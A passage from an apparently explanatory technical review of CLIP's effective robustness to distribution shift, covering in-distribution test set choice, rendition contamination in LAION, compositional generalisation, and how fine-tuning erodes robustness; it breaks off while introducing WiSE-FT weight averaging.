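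The OOD test sets have a similar problem. Shi and colleagues acknowledged that images unfamiliar to an ImageNet model may be familiar to one trained on web data. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) makes the same criticism of the synthetic distortions in a popular ImageNet benchmark, since web data already contain many blurred and heavily compressed images. It introduces six new distortions as replacements.

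The two measures' rankings can be negatively correlated for models trained on the same dataset. Among the LAION models, Shi and colleagues found a rank correlation of −0.49 between single-ID and multi-ID effective robustness on ImageNetV2 (with LAION as the single ID test set), but 0.65 on ImageNet-R. They recommend the multi-ID measure mainly for comparing models trained on different data.

### How both views can be right

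Fang, Ilharco and colleagues hold that training data determine a model's trend line. This is compatible with Shi and colleagues' claim that there is no gain after controlling for both ID accuracies. The training data determine a model's accuracy on ImageNet, on web images and on renditions. In a plot of only two of these accuracies, models trained on data from different sources form separate lines, and adding another ID accuracy can bring the lines into one plane.

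In Nguyen and colleagues' formula, a source's trend line is steeper if the source's direction is closer to the OOD test set's direction or further from the ID test set's. Nguyen and colleagues emphasised closeness to the OOD test set, while Shi and colleagues emphasised distance from the ID test set.

Swapping the ID test set helps to tell these apart. Suppose the directions of ImageNet and YFCC are 40° apart, all the test sets are equally noisy, and the OOD test set is halfway between the two sources. The slopes against ImageNet are then 0.94 for ImageNet models and 1.23 for YFCC models, and the two values switch when YFCC is the ID test set. If the OOD test set is instead 20° beyond YFCC, and so 60° from ImageNet, the slopes against ImageNet are 0.50 for ImageNet models and 1.23 for YFCC models. The slopes against YFCC are 0.65 and 0.94, so the YFCC models are ahead on both plots.

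The real results differ between test sets in a similar way. When Shi and colleagues used the YFCC test set as the ID test set, the ImageNet models moved ahead of the YFCC models on ImageNetV2. On ImageNet-R, the YFCC models lost their lead, but the ImageNet models did not move ahead. This suggests that the YFCC models' apparent robustness on ImageNetV2 was mostly due to the choice of ID test set, while on ImageNet-R part of it came from YFCC being closer to the renditions.

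Radford and colleagues' figures allow an estimate of how much the choice of ID test set could matter for OpenAI's CLIP. Their linear probe raised CLIP's ImageNet accuracy by 9.2 points, or 0.60 on the logit scale. Zero-shot CLIP's lead over a ResNet-101 with the same ImageNet accuracy was 0.26 on the logit scale on ImageNetV2 and 2.58 on ImageNet-R. If the probe's gain equals the accuracy that zero-shot CLIP lost by not training on ImageNet, and the trend line has a slope of 1, that loss could explain the whole lead on ImageNetV2 but less than a quarter of the lead on ImageNet-R. Even with a slope of 2, it would explain less than half of the lead on ImageNet-R. The estimate is crude because retraining the whole network might have raised ImageNet accuracy further, and because some of the measured gain carried over to ImageNetV2.

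The differences between web sources are also hard to explain by the choice of ID test set. If that choice explained them, a source that matches ImageNet poorly should have a higher line on every OOD test set. But Nguyen and colleagues found that RedCaps did best on ObjectNet and Shutterstock did best on ImageNet-Sketch. These changes in ranking must come from how each source relates to each OOD test set. *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (2024) reports a similar pattern for individual visual factors. CLIP models trained on LAION were more robust to changes in an object's shape, while those trained on OpenAI's private web collection were more robust to changes in background and pose.

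The two views still describe the large gains on renditions differently. Shi and colleagues would say that a LAION model does about as well on renditions as its accuracy on ImageNet and LAION predicts, and so has no extra robustness. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues would say that the LAION model's training data made it more robust than an ImageNet model with the same ImageNet accuracy. The scores are the same in both accounts, but a user can learn which model to choose for drawings only from the second.

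### Later responses

Several later studies have kept ImageNet as the only ID test set. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) uses the single-ID formula with a line fitted to standard ImageNet models, and Mayilvahanan and colleagues also plot effective robustness against ImageNet accuracy alone.

Shi, Gare and colleagues (2024) replied directly in *LCA-on-the-Line*, objecting that the multi-ID method requires several evaluations of each model. They kept one ID test set but replaced accuracy with the severity of a model's mistakes. Their measure uses WordNet, a database that arranges concepts in a hierarchy, to find the narrowest category that contains both the correct class and the predicted one. Mistaking a cat for a dog counts as less severe than mistaking it for a car, because "cat" and "dog" share a much narrower category. They expected a model that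 relies on an animal's shape to make milder mistakes than one that relies on the grass behind it.

Across 36 models trained on labels and 39 trained with language, ImageNet accuracy explained almost none of the variation on ImageNet-R, with an r² of 0.020. Using the severity of mistakes on ImageNet as the predictor instead raised r² to 0.779. The same change raised r² from 0.273 to 0.915 on ObjectNet but lowered it from 0.962 to 0.339 on ImageNetV2, so mistake severity can't replace accuracy as a predictor for shifts close to ImageNet.

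This approach works for models with secret training data. Shi, Gare and colleagues treat ImageNet as a fixed point of reference and don't claim it is ID for every model. But their result is open to the same doubt as the plane, because the severity of mistakes may simply separate models trained with language from the rest. In their examples, a CLIP model with a ResNet-50 makes milder mistakes than an ordinary ResNet-50, even though its ImageNet accuracy is 15 points lower.

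*A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) makes a related argument about the OOD test set. Researchers had designed most OOD test sets around the weaknesses of ImageNet models, but Wang and colleagues used a CLIP model to find hard images. They collected photographs of 45 kinds of animal, sorted them by background, and for each animal chose the backgrounds on which the model did best and worst. The model recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow and 70.9% of those on grass. The resulting test set, CounterAnimal, contains 7,174 easy photographs and 5,926 hard ones.

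On this shift, the ImageNet models' trend line was above the CLIP models' line. The gap depends on which models are compared. A ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet and a CLIP model of the same design, trained on carefully filtered web data, both score 85.0% on the easy photographs, but the ImageNet model scores 75.0% on the hard ones and the CLIP model 70.6%. OpenAI's CLIP ViT-B/16 roughly matches VGG-11, an old ImageNet network, on both the easy and the hard photographs.

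CounterAnimal's selection favours ImageNet models, much as ImageNet-A's selection works against weak ones, so it doesn't show that these models are more robust in general. It also isn't clear that backgrounds cause the drop. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) attributes CLIP's errors on such benchmarks to viewpoint, scale and confusion between similar classes, and *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) also argues that backgrounds alone can't explain the gaps. Still, an OOD test set chosen with a CLIP model reversed the usual order of the two groups, just as the YFCC ID test set did.

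### Experiments that could decide between the explanations

Researchers could test the multi-ID explanation on models trained on a third source of data. They would fit the plane to models trained on ImageNet, LAION and mixtures of the two, then use it to predict the OOD accuracy of models trained on RedCaps or Shutterstock. If ID accuracy accounts for OOD accuracy, the new models should be close to the plane. If they miss it by amounts that depend on their source and on the OOD test set, the training data must affect OOD accuracy in ways that the two ID accuracies don't capture. This test departs from the rule that the ID test sets should cover every model's training data, but that rule is also why a good fit is so easy to obtain.

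For renditions, researchers could remove drawings from the LAION test set and refit the plane. Mayilvahanan and colleagues have already built LAION-Natural, 57 million LAION images chosen to contain only photographs. One could train CLIP models on it and on equally large random samples of LAION, then compare their ImageNet-R accuracy when they are equally accurate on ImageNet and on LAION photographs. If the models that had seen renditions still did better, the difference would be due to their training data.

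## The case that web data already contain the supposedly new domains

Web collections such as LAION contain many drawings, while ImageNet contains almost none. A model trained on web data may therefore do well on ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R because it has already learned from drawings. Its height above the trend line would then be weak evidence of how well it handles an unfamiliar style.

Web data may contain copies of a test set's images, or near-copies such as crops. They may also contain different images in the style that the test set is meant to hold out, which is called domain contamination. A search for copies, like the one by Radford and colleagues, can't detect domain contamination.

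Pretraining data contain copies of test images, but too few to explain CLIP's gain. *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (2025) reports leaked test images in pretraining data for every benchmark it examines. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, found near-copies in LAION of 3.1% of the images in ImageNet-Sketch, 1% of those in ImageNet-R and none of those in ObjectNet. Even if a model recognised every copied sketch only because it had seen the copy, this would add about 3 points to its accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch, where CLIP's lead is more than 30 points.

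### Removing the closest matches

Mayilvahanan and colleagues therefore also considered images that resemble a test image in subject and style without being copies. They measured similarity by comparing a CLIP image network's outputs for two images, on a scale where identical images score 1. CLIP's accuracy on test images rose with the similarity of their closest match in LAION. It recognised 35% of the sketches whose closest match scored 0.38, and 69% of those with a copy.

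This correlation alone doesn't show that the matches help, since a typical, easily recognised image will tend to have more of them. So they removed 50, 100 or 150 million images from LAION, starting with those most similar to a test set, and retrained CLIP each time. Accuracy on that test set fell much faster than when they removed images at random. When they started with the least similar images instead, they could discard half the collection with almost no loss of accuracy. Removing the images most similar to the test sets sometimes improved accuracy on handwritten digits and house numbers, so those images weren't simply the best ones in LAION.

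Similarity to the pretraining data predicts accuracy less well once a model has had further training. Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, studied a CLIP-based model fine-tuned on some image styles and tested on others. How similar a test image was to its closest match in LAION only weakly predicted the model's accuracy. A much better predictor was how well CLIP's output for the image had matched its output for the correct class name before fine-tuning. But that is nearly the same as measuring whether CLIP already recognised the image, and it doesn't explain how CLIP learned to recognise it.

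For their main experiment, Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed far fewer images, chosen so that LAION would contain no closer match to any test image than ImageNet does. For example, if the ImageNet photograph most similar to a test sketch of a dog had a similarity of 0.7, they would remove every LAION image with a higher similarity to that sketch. They repeated this for each image in the test set. They had already removed duplicates within LAION, which left about 200 million images, and they added ImageNet's training images to this set.

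| Close matches removed | Images removed (millions) | ImageNet (%) | ImageNetV2 (%) | ObjectNet (%) | ImageNet-A (%) | ImageNet-R (%) | ImageNet-Sketch (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 68.7 | 59.7 | 44.0 | 23.3 | 72.9 | 50.2 |
| To ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 | 68.3 | 59.5 | 44.1 | 22.7 | 69.4 | 44.8 |
| To ImageNet-R | 5.7 | 68.7 | 59.6 | 45.1 | 23.4 | 69.5 | 46.9 |
| To all six test sets | 12.4 | 68.1 | 58.6 | 44.4 | 22.2 | 67.9 | 44.1 |

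Accuracy fell noticeably only on sketches and renditions. For a model with 68.3% accuracy on ImageNet, the trend line of ImageNet-trained models predicts about 14% on ImageNet-Sketch. The model trained without close matches to that test set scored 44.8% on it, so it kept about 30 of roughly 36 points of effective robustness. Mayilvahanan and colleagues concluded that close similarity between training and test images contributes to CLIP's performance but can't be the main reason, and that LAION's scale and diversity must help CLIP learn more general features.

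The method equalises only the similarity of the closest match to each test image. In the example, a looser sketch of a dog with a similarity of 0.65 would stay in the training data, and so would most sketches of teapots. After pruning, LAION still had 8.9 million images just below the cut-off for ImageNet-Sketch, while ImageNet had 131,000. Mayilvahanan and colleagues acknowledged that they had not removed whole domains, which would have required a classifier that recognises a domain almost perfectly. They doubted that the boundary could be drawn. It is unclear, for example, whether a photograph of a tattooed arm counts as a rendition.

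### A classifier for photographs and renditions

A year later, much of the same group built such a classifier for *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*. Mayilvahanan and colleagues counted an image as a photograph if it preserved fine surface detail, and as a rendition if its textures were flat or simplified. They put collages, images that were mostly text, and tattoos on clearly visible skin in a third, ambiguous category.

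One of the researchers labelled 19,000 random LAION images by these rules. The group trained classifiers on 13,000 of them and kept 3,000 for validation and 3,000 for testing. Two colleagues relabelled the test images, and the majority label matched the original for 93% of them. For the final sorting, the group used one classifier to pick out photographs and another to pick out renditions. They raised each classifier's threshold until 98% of the validation images it selected were correct. On the test images, 95% of the selected photographs and 98% of the selected renditions were correct.

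Such a strict threshold makes the selected images reliable but misses many others. On the validation images, the classifiers found only 41% of the photographs and 35% of the renditions. From the 200 million LAION images, they selected 57 million photographs for LAION-Natural and 16 million renditions for LAION-Rendition. Both datasets leave out the remaining images, many of which were probably ordinary photographs that scored below the threshold.

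The 2023 pruning removed close matches to all six test sets, leaving 187 million LAION images. According to the same classifiers, at least 6.4% of these, or about 12 million, were renditions. With ordinary thresholds, the estimate is 11.8%. Comparing these shares with those for the full collection suggests that the pruning removed only a fifth to a quarter of LAION's renditions. The pruned model's 44% on ImageNet-Sketch is therefore no evidence that CLIP can recognise sketches without training on any.

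The test sets were also less pure than researchers had assumed. Among 1,000 hand-labelled images from ImageNet-R, 22 were photographs and 119 were ambiguous. DomainNet covers 345 classes in six styles, and a tenth of the images labelled from its widely used painting set were photographs. Mayilvahanan and colleagues used their classifiers to clean the test sets, which reduced ImageNet-R from 30,000 images to about 16,000.

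### CLIP trained on photographs alone

They then trained CLIP models from scratch on 57 million image-text pairs each, varying only the kinds of images. The table gives average accuracy on the cleaned test sets, five of photographs and seven of renditions.

| Training data | Share of renditions in training | Accuracy on photographs (%) | Accuracy on renditions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-Natural | Near zero | 39.72 | 17.81 |
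| Random sample of LAION | 8–14% | 36.99 | 39.58 |
| LAION-Natural with 13 million images replaced by renditions | 23% | 38.97 | 40.78 |
| LAION-Natural with 16 million images replaced by renditions | 28% | 38.58 | 42.07 |

CLIP trained without renditions was less than half as accurate on them as CLIP trained on the random sample. It was slightly more accurate on photographs, so the difference on renditions can't be due to a generally weaker model, and nearly all of it is a difference in effective robustness.

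On the original test sets, the model trained on photographs appeared to do better with renditions, scoring 21.98%. The other models' scores changed by about a point or less when the test sets were cleaned. Some of the photograph-trained model's apparent success probably came from photographs and mixed images in the rendition test sets.

The random sample contains ambiguous images as well as renditions, so comparing it with LAION-Natural does not isolate the effect of renditions. The two mixtures provide a better control because they contain only images that the classifiers confidently placed in one group or the other. Between them, replacing 13 million photographs with renditions raised accuracy on renditions by 23 points. Ambiguous images may still matter, because the model trained on the random sample, which contained perhaps 4.5 to 8 million renditions, did almost as well as the model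 trained on the mixture with 13 million. Either the benefit of adding renditions levels off quickly or images that combine both styles help too.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues did not control which objects appeared in the two datasets, so LAION-Rendition may show more of the tested objects. Such a difference is unlikely to explain most of the 23-point gain, because accuracy on photographs of largely the same classes hardly changed.

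They repeated the comparison at sizes from 4 million to 57 million pairs. On most rendition test sets, the model trained on photographs reached about 40% of the accuracy of the model trained on the random sample at every size, so they expect the result to hold for larger datasets. They also removed the few renditions from ImageNet and retrained ordinary classifiers on the rest. This made no significant difference, so the ImageNet models' trend line is a fair reference for models that have seen almost no renditions. On sketches and renditions, the CLIP models trained on LAION-Natural were much closer to that line than models trained on all of LAION.

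The group concluded that web data merely create "the illusion of OOD generalization", and for renditions the evidence largely supports them. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues had not specified which property of the training distribution matters. For this shift, it is largely the presence of renditions.

### Unlearning as a cheaper test

Retraining CLIP without a given domain takes a lot of compute. In *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild*, Son, Zhao and colleagues (2025) instead tried to make an already trained model forget one. They adjusted CLIP's image network until a small classifier could no longer distinguish the network's outputs for DomainNet images from its outputs for random noise. To preserve the model's other abilities, they simultaneously trained it on 595,000 ordinary captioned images. As a control, they trained another copy of CLIP only on the captioned images.

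Accuracy on DomainNet's sketches was 57.2% for the control and 45.5% after unlearning. But accuracy on DomainNet's photographs also fell, from 80.7% to 73.3%, and accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch barely changed, from 31.5% to 30.7%. If unlearning had removed the ability to recognise sketches, accuracy should have fallen sharply on both sets of sketches. It seems instead to have removed something specific to DomainNet, so this kind of unlearning is a poor substitute for training without the domain.

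Son and colleagues offer a second result in support of the contamination account. After fine-tuning on ImageNet, CLIP did worse on datasets that were further from ImageNet, with a correlation of −0.76 across 33 datasets. Their distance measure averages an image score and a class-name score. Alone, the image score had a correlation of −0.10 with performance, and the class-name score −0.61. Unfamiliar classes therefore appear to explain much more of this pattern than unfamiliar styles.

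### How many renditions to include

Mayilvahanan and colleagues also varied the proportions of photographs and renditions while keeping the total number of images fixed. The range of mixtures that gave the best combined accuracy on the two kinds of test set was about the same at each dataset size they tried.

They report that range inconsistently. The text puts it between one rendition for every three photographs and equal numbers, while the plot's caption puts it between equal numbers and three renditions for every photograph, so the two ranges overlap only at equal numbers. The accuracies in the table above don't show which range is right. Going from 13 to 16 million renditions still improved the combined result slightly, but the largest mixture had only one rendition for every 2.6 photographs, and there were no more renditions to add. Any such optimum also depends on giving the two kinds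 of test set equal weight, which a developer of a wildlife camera, for example, would have no reason to do.

The model trained with 13 million renditions lost less than a point on photographs, so the two domains diluted each other much less than Nguyen and colleagues' mixtures of web sources might have suggested.

In another experiment, the group kept the training photographs fixed and gradually added renditions. The more photographs a model had trained on, the fewer renditions it needed to reach a given accuracy on renditions. The model evidently learns things from photographs that help it with renditions, but it uses them much better after seeing some renditions. Adding a few renditions also improved accuracy on renditions more than adding a much larger number of photographs.

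### The gain that remains on photographs

The models trained on LAION-Natural lost most of their advantage on renditions, but on the photographs in ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A, their effective robustness matched that of models trained on all of LAION. Mayilvahanan and colleagues explain that their filter does not remove the photographs that matter most for these tests. Renditions in the training data therefore account for most of the gain on drawings and paintings, but almost none of the gain on photographs.

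CLIP's gain on photographs is large on some of these test sets. In 2023 comparisons by Mayilvahanan and colleagues, a CLIP model trained on LAION scored 62.9% on ImageNet, about 14 points below the 77.2% of a ResNet-101 trained on ImageNet. Yet the CLIP model led by 43.9% to 36.6% on ObjectNet and by 21.6% to 4.5% on ImageNet-A. The filtering of ImageNet-A exaggerates the gap on that test set, and the choice of in-distribution test set could explain CLIP's small gain on ImageNetV2. The gain on ObjectNet is the hardest of the three to explain away.

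Close matches don't explain ObjectNet either. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found no near-copies of ObjectNet images in LAION, and the closest matches in LAION were about as similar as those in ImageNet. Removing the 266,000 LAION images that were closer to an ObjectNet image than anything in ImageNet was changed ObjectNet accuracy by only 0.3 points. However, their similarity measure comes from CLIP and may not capture the unusual viewpoints and backgrounds that make ObjectNet difficult. LAION may cover those better than ImageNet does, and if so, domain coverage would explain the gain on ObjectNet too. Nobody has yet separated LAION's photographs by viewpoint the way Mayilvahanan and colleagues separated photographs from renditions.

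Researchers can also look for robustness beyond coverage by testing models on images that the web is unlikely to contain. Li and colleagues designed their LAION-C benchmark for this purpose, with six distortions that include rebuilding a photograph as a mosaic of other pictures, cutting it into bent vertical lines and covering it with stickers. By a standard measure of the distance between two sets of images, LAION-C is further from LAION than the older benchmark of blur and noise is, at about 70 compared with 40.

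Li and colleagues tested 58 vision models and 19 people on 16 broad classes, where random guessing would be right about 6% of the time. The best models matched the best human participants on mosaics, vertical lines and digital glitches, though people did better when the vertical lines were strongest. The best models did far better than people on the other three distortions. One large model, pretrained on 2 billion LAION image-text pairs and then fine-tuned on ImageNet, recognised 51% of the images made of vertical lines and 88% of those with a checkerboard of light and dark squares.

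These results count against the idea that web-trained models succeed only on kinds of images they have already seen. They are weaker evidence about effective robustness, because they compare models with people rather than with a trend line. The distortions are also synthetic, and robustness to synthetic shifts poorly predicts robustness to natural ones.

### Recognising new objects in a familiar style

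The results of the 2023 and 2024 studies seem to conflict because the studies removed different images from the training data. Removing the closest matches to test sketches left millions of other sketches in the training data, and accuracy fell by about 5 points. Removing almost all renditions more than halved accuracy on renditions. These results suggest that CLIP can learn what sketches look like from sketches of some objects and use this to recognise sketches of others. Researchers call this compositional generalisation, because the model has seen the object and the style separately but not together.

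Kempf and colleagues reinterpret the 2023 study in this way, and their own smaller experiments support the reinterpretation. They compared a model trained almost entirely on photographs with one also trained on sketches of the tested classes. Sketches of unrelated objects, together with images in other styles, closed about 70% of the gap between the two models. Without the other styles, the sketches closed only about 30%. The experiments match the 2023 study only loosely, because pruning by similarity would also have left in some unusual sketches of the tested classes.

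Recognising a sketch of a dog after seeing sketches only of other things is still an achievement, even if the style is not new, because the model has not memorised the answer. Calling CLIP's robustness to renditions an illusion is fair if the claim was that CLIP can handle styles it has never seen, but too harsh as a description of everything CLIP does with the renditions in its training data.

Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, tested CLIP on images combining objects that never occurred together in its pretraining data. They could accurately predict its performance from how often each object had appeared separately. They infer that CLIP learns to represent objects independently and can recombine them. If styles work the same way, performance on sketches of dogs should depend on how many dogs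 and how many sketches the model has seen. But in the experiments by Kempf and colleagues, CLIP failed on unseen classes of Quickdraw drawings, which shows that a style doesn't always combine so easily with new objects.

In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025), Uselis, Dittadi and Oh varied the amount of data separately from the variety of concepts and combinations in it. Greater variety improved generalisation to new combinations, but more data alone did not. When models saw enough combinations, they came to represent an image as a sum of parts, roughly "dog" plus "sketch". Uselis and colleagues prove that a model with such a representation can generalise perfectly after seeing only a few combinations. CLIP and the image-only model DINO did better than chance on the paper's tests but far from perfectly, which suggests that they have only partly learned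 this structure.

### What could explain the rest

For renditions, the next step is to repeat the experiment by Kempf and colleagues with tens of millions of images. They suggested starting from LAION-Natural but lacked the computing power to do it. Researchers would add renditions of some objects and hold back all renditions of others, which requires sorting LAION's renditions by object as well as by style. Accuracy on the held-back objects would show how much of CLIP's gain comes from learning a style and how much from having seen each object drawn.

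For photographs, researchers would need to restrict LAION-Natural. They could train a classifier to recognise unusual viewpoints, much as Mayilvahanan and colleagues did for renditions, and use it to build a subset in which objects appear from the angles typical of ImageNet. They could do the same for backgrounds. They would then train CLIP on each subset and on a random subset of equal size, and compare accuracy on ObjectNet at equal ImageNet accuracy. If removing the unusual viewpoints or backgrounds eliminated the gain on ObjectNet, domain coverage would explain that gain as well.

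If the gain remained, CLIP's training method and the choice of in-distribution test set would become more likely explanations. Researchers could test both explanations on the same photographs by training classifiers on labels derived from captions and by using a second in-distribution test set.

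## Why fine-tuning returns models to the trend line

Fitting just a linear probe to CLIP's features on ImageNet eliminated most of its effective robustness. Fine-tuning, in which a pretrained model trains further on one task's labelled data, affects many other models in the same way. This is odd if a model owes its robustness to its pretraining data, because the model has still learned from millions of varied images. Developers usually fine-tune a model before they use it, so they could lose the benefit of its varied pretraining data.

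### How effective robustness rises and falls

Most studies of effective robustness tested models only after training had finished. In *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021) instead tested them after every pass through the fine-tuning data. They fine-tuned BiT models, a family of large ResNets that Google had pretrained on labelled images from JFT, ImageNet, or a larger version of ImageNet with about 21,000 classes. They also fine-tuned six older networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on CIFAR-10.1, a re-creation of that dataset's test set.

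The pretrained models rose above the trend line early in fine-tuning, peaked, and then fell back towards it. Randomly initialised models with the same architectures stayed close to the line throughout. This pattern changed little with the learning rate, the loss function, or whether the whole network or only its last layer was trained.

How much effective robustness fine-tuning removed depended on the test set. Andreassen and colleagues fine-tuned one large JFT model on ImageNet and tested it on three shifts. By the end of training, the model had lost all its effective robustness on ImageNetV2 but kept some on ImageNet-R and ObjectNet. This may explain why Taori and colleagues found only small gains on ImageNetV2 among models with extra training data, since those models had typically finished training on ImageNet before testing.

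When Andreassen and colleagues pretrained BiT models on random fractions of JFT and fine-tuned them on CIFAR-10, peak effective robustness rose with the number of pretraining images, then leveled off. They suspected it leveled off because every model trained for the same number of steps, regardless of dataset size. Peaks were higher after pretraining on the 21,000-class version of ImageNet than on ordinary ImageNet, and highest after pretraining on JFT. Larger networks also had higher peaks.

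Training on a narrower dataset between pretraining and fine-tuning lowered a model's peak effective robustness. Two BiT models were pretrained on the same varied, 21,000-class dataset. One was then fine-tuned directly on CIFAR-10, while the other trained on ordinary ImageNet first and reached a peak about 1 point lower.

The choice of fine-tuning examples also affected effective robustness. Andreassen and colleagues fine-tuned models on the 5,000 easiest, the 5,000 hardest or 5,000 random CIFAR-10 images. The hardest images gave the most effective robustness, even in models without pretraining, but lower final accuracy than the random ones. This may be because hard CIFAR-10 images resemble CIFAR-10.1 more closely, or it may be because they are more varied. Changing the difficulty of the examples during training did not produce a model with both high accuracy and high effective robustness.

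### A zero-shot model without captions

Andreassen and colleagues also tested whether a zero-shot model can have effective robustness without CLIP's training method. They took a BiT model pretrained on JFT's labels, matched JFT's classes to ImageNet's with hand-built rules, and tested the model without training it on ImageNet. Its ImageNet accuracy was about 5 points below the best zero-shot CLIP model's, but its effective robustness on ImageNetV2 was the same.

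A model can therefore match CLIP's gain on ImageNetV2 without captions or a contrastive objective. Andreassen and colleagues took this as a sign that zero-shot evaluation accounts for much of CLIP's robustness. The result could equally reflect the pretraining data, since JFT, like CLIP's training set, is far larger and more varied than ImageNet. CLIP's gain is also smallest on ImageNetV2, so the comparison is weak evidence about robustness to renditions.

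### Images that standard models get wrong

The label-trained BiT model also resembled CLIP in how its mistakes differed from those of standard classifiers. Mania and Sra had argued that the trend line exists because a weaker model is seldom right where a stronger one is wrong, and had guessed that CLIP is an exception. Andreassen and colleagues confirmed the guess, finding that zero-shot CLIP and a BiT model stopped at its peak were each right where a stronger model was wrong more often than any of the standard models. After the BiT model had finished fine-tuning, its mistakes resembled those of standard models again.

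Every standard model in Andreassen and colleagues' collection misclassified the same 4.8% of ImageNet's test images. The effectively robust BiT model with the highest ImageNet accuracy got 10% of these right, and zero-shot CLIP about 8%. The BiT model's 237 correct answers came from 198 classes, with at most three from any one class. The researchers looked through all 237 and saw no pattern. They suggested that pretraining on varied data changes which images are difficult for a model.

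However, a model can make different mistakes from standard models and still have little effective robustness. CLIP with a linear probe had almost none on ImageNetV2, even though its mistakes differed more from those of standard models than standard models' mistakes differed from one another.

### Rising ImageNet accuracy and falling OOD accuracy

A model can lose effective robustness while improving on both ImageNet and the OOD test set. This happens when its OOD accuracy rises by less than the trend line predicts, which moves the model closer to the line. A drop in OOD accuracy is more serious.

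In *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021) trained CLIP on ImageNet in two ways, by fitting only a linear classifier and by training the whole image network along with the classifier.

| CLIP model | ImageNet (%) | ImageNetV2 (%) | ImageNet-R (%) | ImageNet-Sketch (%) | ObjectNet (%) | ImageNet-A (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 76.6 | 70.5 | 89.0 | 60.9 | 69.1 | 77.7 |
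| Linear classifier only | 85.2 | 75.8 | 85.3 | 58.7 | 67.2 | 76.1 |
| Whole network | 86.2 | 76.8 | 79.8 | 57.9 | 63.3 | 65.4 |

On ImageNetV2, fine-tuning the whole network raised accuracy by 6.3 points. The trend line that Andreassen and colleagues fitted for this test set is

logit(β(x)) = 0.9225 · logit(x) − 0.4896.

Relative to this line, the zero-shot model has 5.8 points of effective robustness, the linear classifier 0.3, and the fully fine-tuned model about zero. The model improved on both test sets, but its effective robustness disappeared because its accuracy rose faster on ImageNet.

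We would expect this return to the trend line if most of zero-shot CLIP's gain on ImageNetV2 came from the choice of ID test set, because fine-tuning removes CLIP's disadvantage on ImageNet.

That account doesn't explain the other four columns, where accuracy fell. The fine-tuned CLIP model lost 9.2 points on ImageNet-R and 12.3 on ImageNet-A. It still stayed above the trend line on ImageNet-R, where it scored 79.8%. A trend line through ResNet-101's scores, even with a slope as steep as 2 on the logit scale, would predict only about 70% on ImageNet-R for a model with 86.2% on ImageNet.

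### Feature distortion

*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) proposes a mechanism for the fall in OOD accuracy. A classifier consists of a feature extractor, which turns an image into a list of numbers, and a head, which turns those numbers into an answer. Developers usually attach a new head with random weights and train both parts together. While the head is still inaccurate, training also changes the features to compensate for it. The features change for images like the training images but much less for others, so the head ends up fitted to features that the other images don't have.

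Kumar and colleagues prove this for a linear network, where the prediction for an input x is v · Bx, with B as the feature extractor and v as the head. Every update to B is built from the training inputs, so B never changes in any direction at right angles to all of them.

Suppose, for example, that each input consists of two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and the right answer is their sum. Pretraining has produced a perfect feature, x₁ + x₂, but x₂ is zero in all the fine-tuning examples. A linear probe learns only the number v that multiplies the feature. It fits the training data when v = 1, and it is then correct for every input. Fine-tuning can also change the weight b that the feature gives to x₁, so its prediction is v(bx₁ + x₂). Any v and b whose product is 1 fit the training data, but only v = b = 1 is correct for every input.

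If v starts at 0 and b at 1, training in very small steps keeps b² − v² equal to 1 and ends with b at about 1.27 and v at about 0.79. The prediction is then x₁ + 0.79x₂, which fits the training data perfectly but gives x₂ about a fifth too little weight. Stopping early would not help, because v rises steadily from 0 and is closest to 1 at the end.

As a remedy, Kumar and colleagues recommend fitting a linear probe first and then fine-tuning the whole network. In the example, fine-tuning then starts with v at 1, so there is no error to correct and the feature stays intact. If the features are imperfect, some error remains for fine-tuning to correct, but starting with a good head reduces how much the features need to change.

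They tested the three methods on ten distribution shifts, using CLIP and several image-only pretrained models.

| Method | Average ID accuracy (%) | Average OOD accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 82.9 | 66.2 |
| Fine-tuning | 85.1 | 59.3 |
| Linear probe, then fine-tuning | 85.7 | 68.9 |

Fine-tuning did worse than the probe on eight of the ten shifts. The exceptions were ImageNetV2 and CIFAR-10.1, which are re-creations of the original test sets. This fits the theory, which requires a large shift. It also requires good pretrained features. When Kumar and colleagues used a weaker pretrained model to classify animals, fine-tuning beat the probe by 71% to 66% on the shifted images.

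They also chose the stopping point and learning rate that gave the best OOD accuracy, which a developer normally could not do. Fine-tuning still averaged only 61.3%, compared with 67.1% for the probe.

The direct evidence of distortion is weaker. On one of the animal datasets, fine-tuning moved the features of ID images by an average distance of 0.0188 and those of OOD images by 0.0167. The ID features moved more, as predicted, but only by about 13%, whereas in the linear theory some directions don't move at all. The two-step method moved both by less than a tenth as much as ordinary fine-tuning, which more clearly supports the idea that a good initial head protects the features.

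Feature distortion also can't be the whole explanation for CLIP. A linear probe leaves the features unchanged, yet in Wortsman and colleagues' experiment it removed nearly all the effective robustness on ImageNetV2 and lowered accuracy on the other four shifts. Their full fine-tuning also started with the head computed from CLIP's text network, which should already suit the features, but it still scored 5.5 points below the probe on ImageNet-R. In Kumar and colleagues' experiment with a smaller CLIP model and a new head, the difference was 18.2 points. A good initial head seems to prevent much, but not all, of the damage.

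The two-step method adds little computation, since fitting a probe takes much less than fine-tuning. But protecting the pretrained features is a disadvantage when the task needs different ones. On satellite images, the method gave 51.8% ID accuracy, compared with 56.5% for ordinary fine-tuning.

### Averaging the weights

Wortsman and colleagues left fine-tuning itself unchanged and combined its result with the original model. Their method, WiSE-FT, takes a weighted average of every weight in the two networks:

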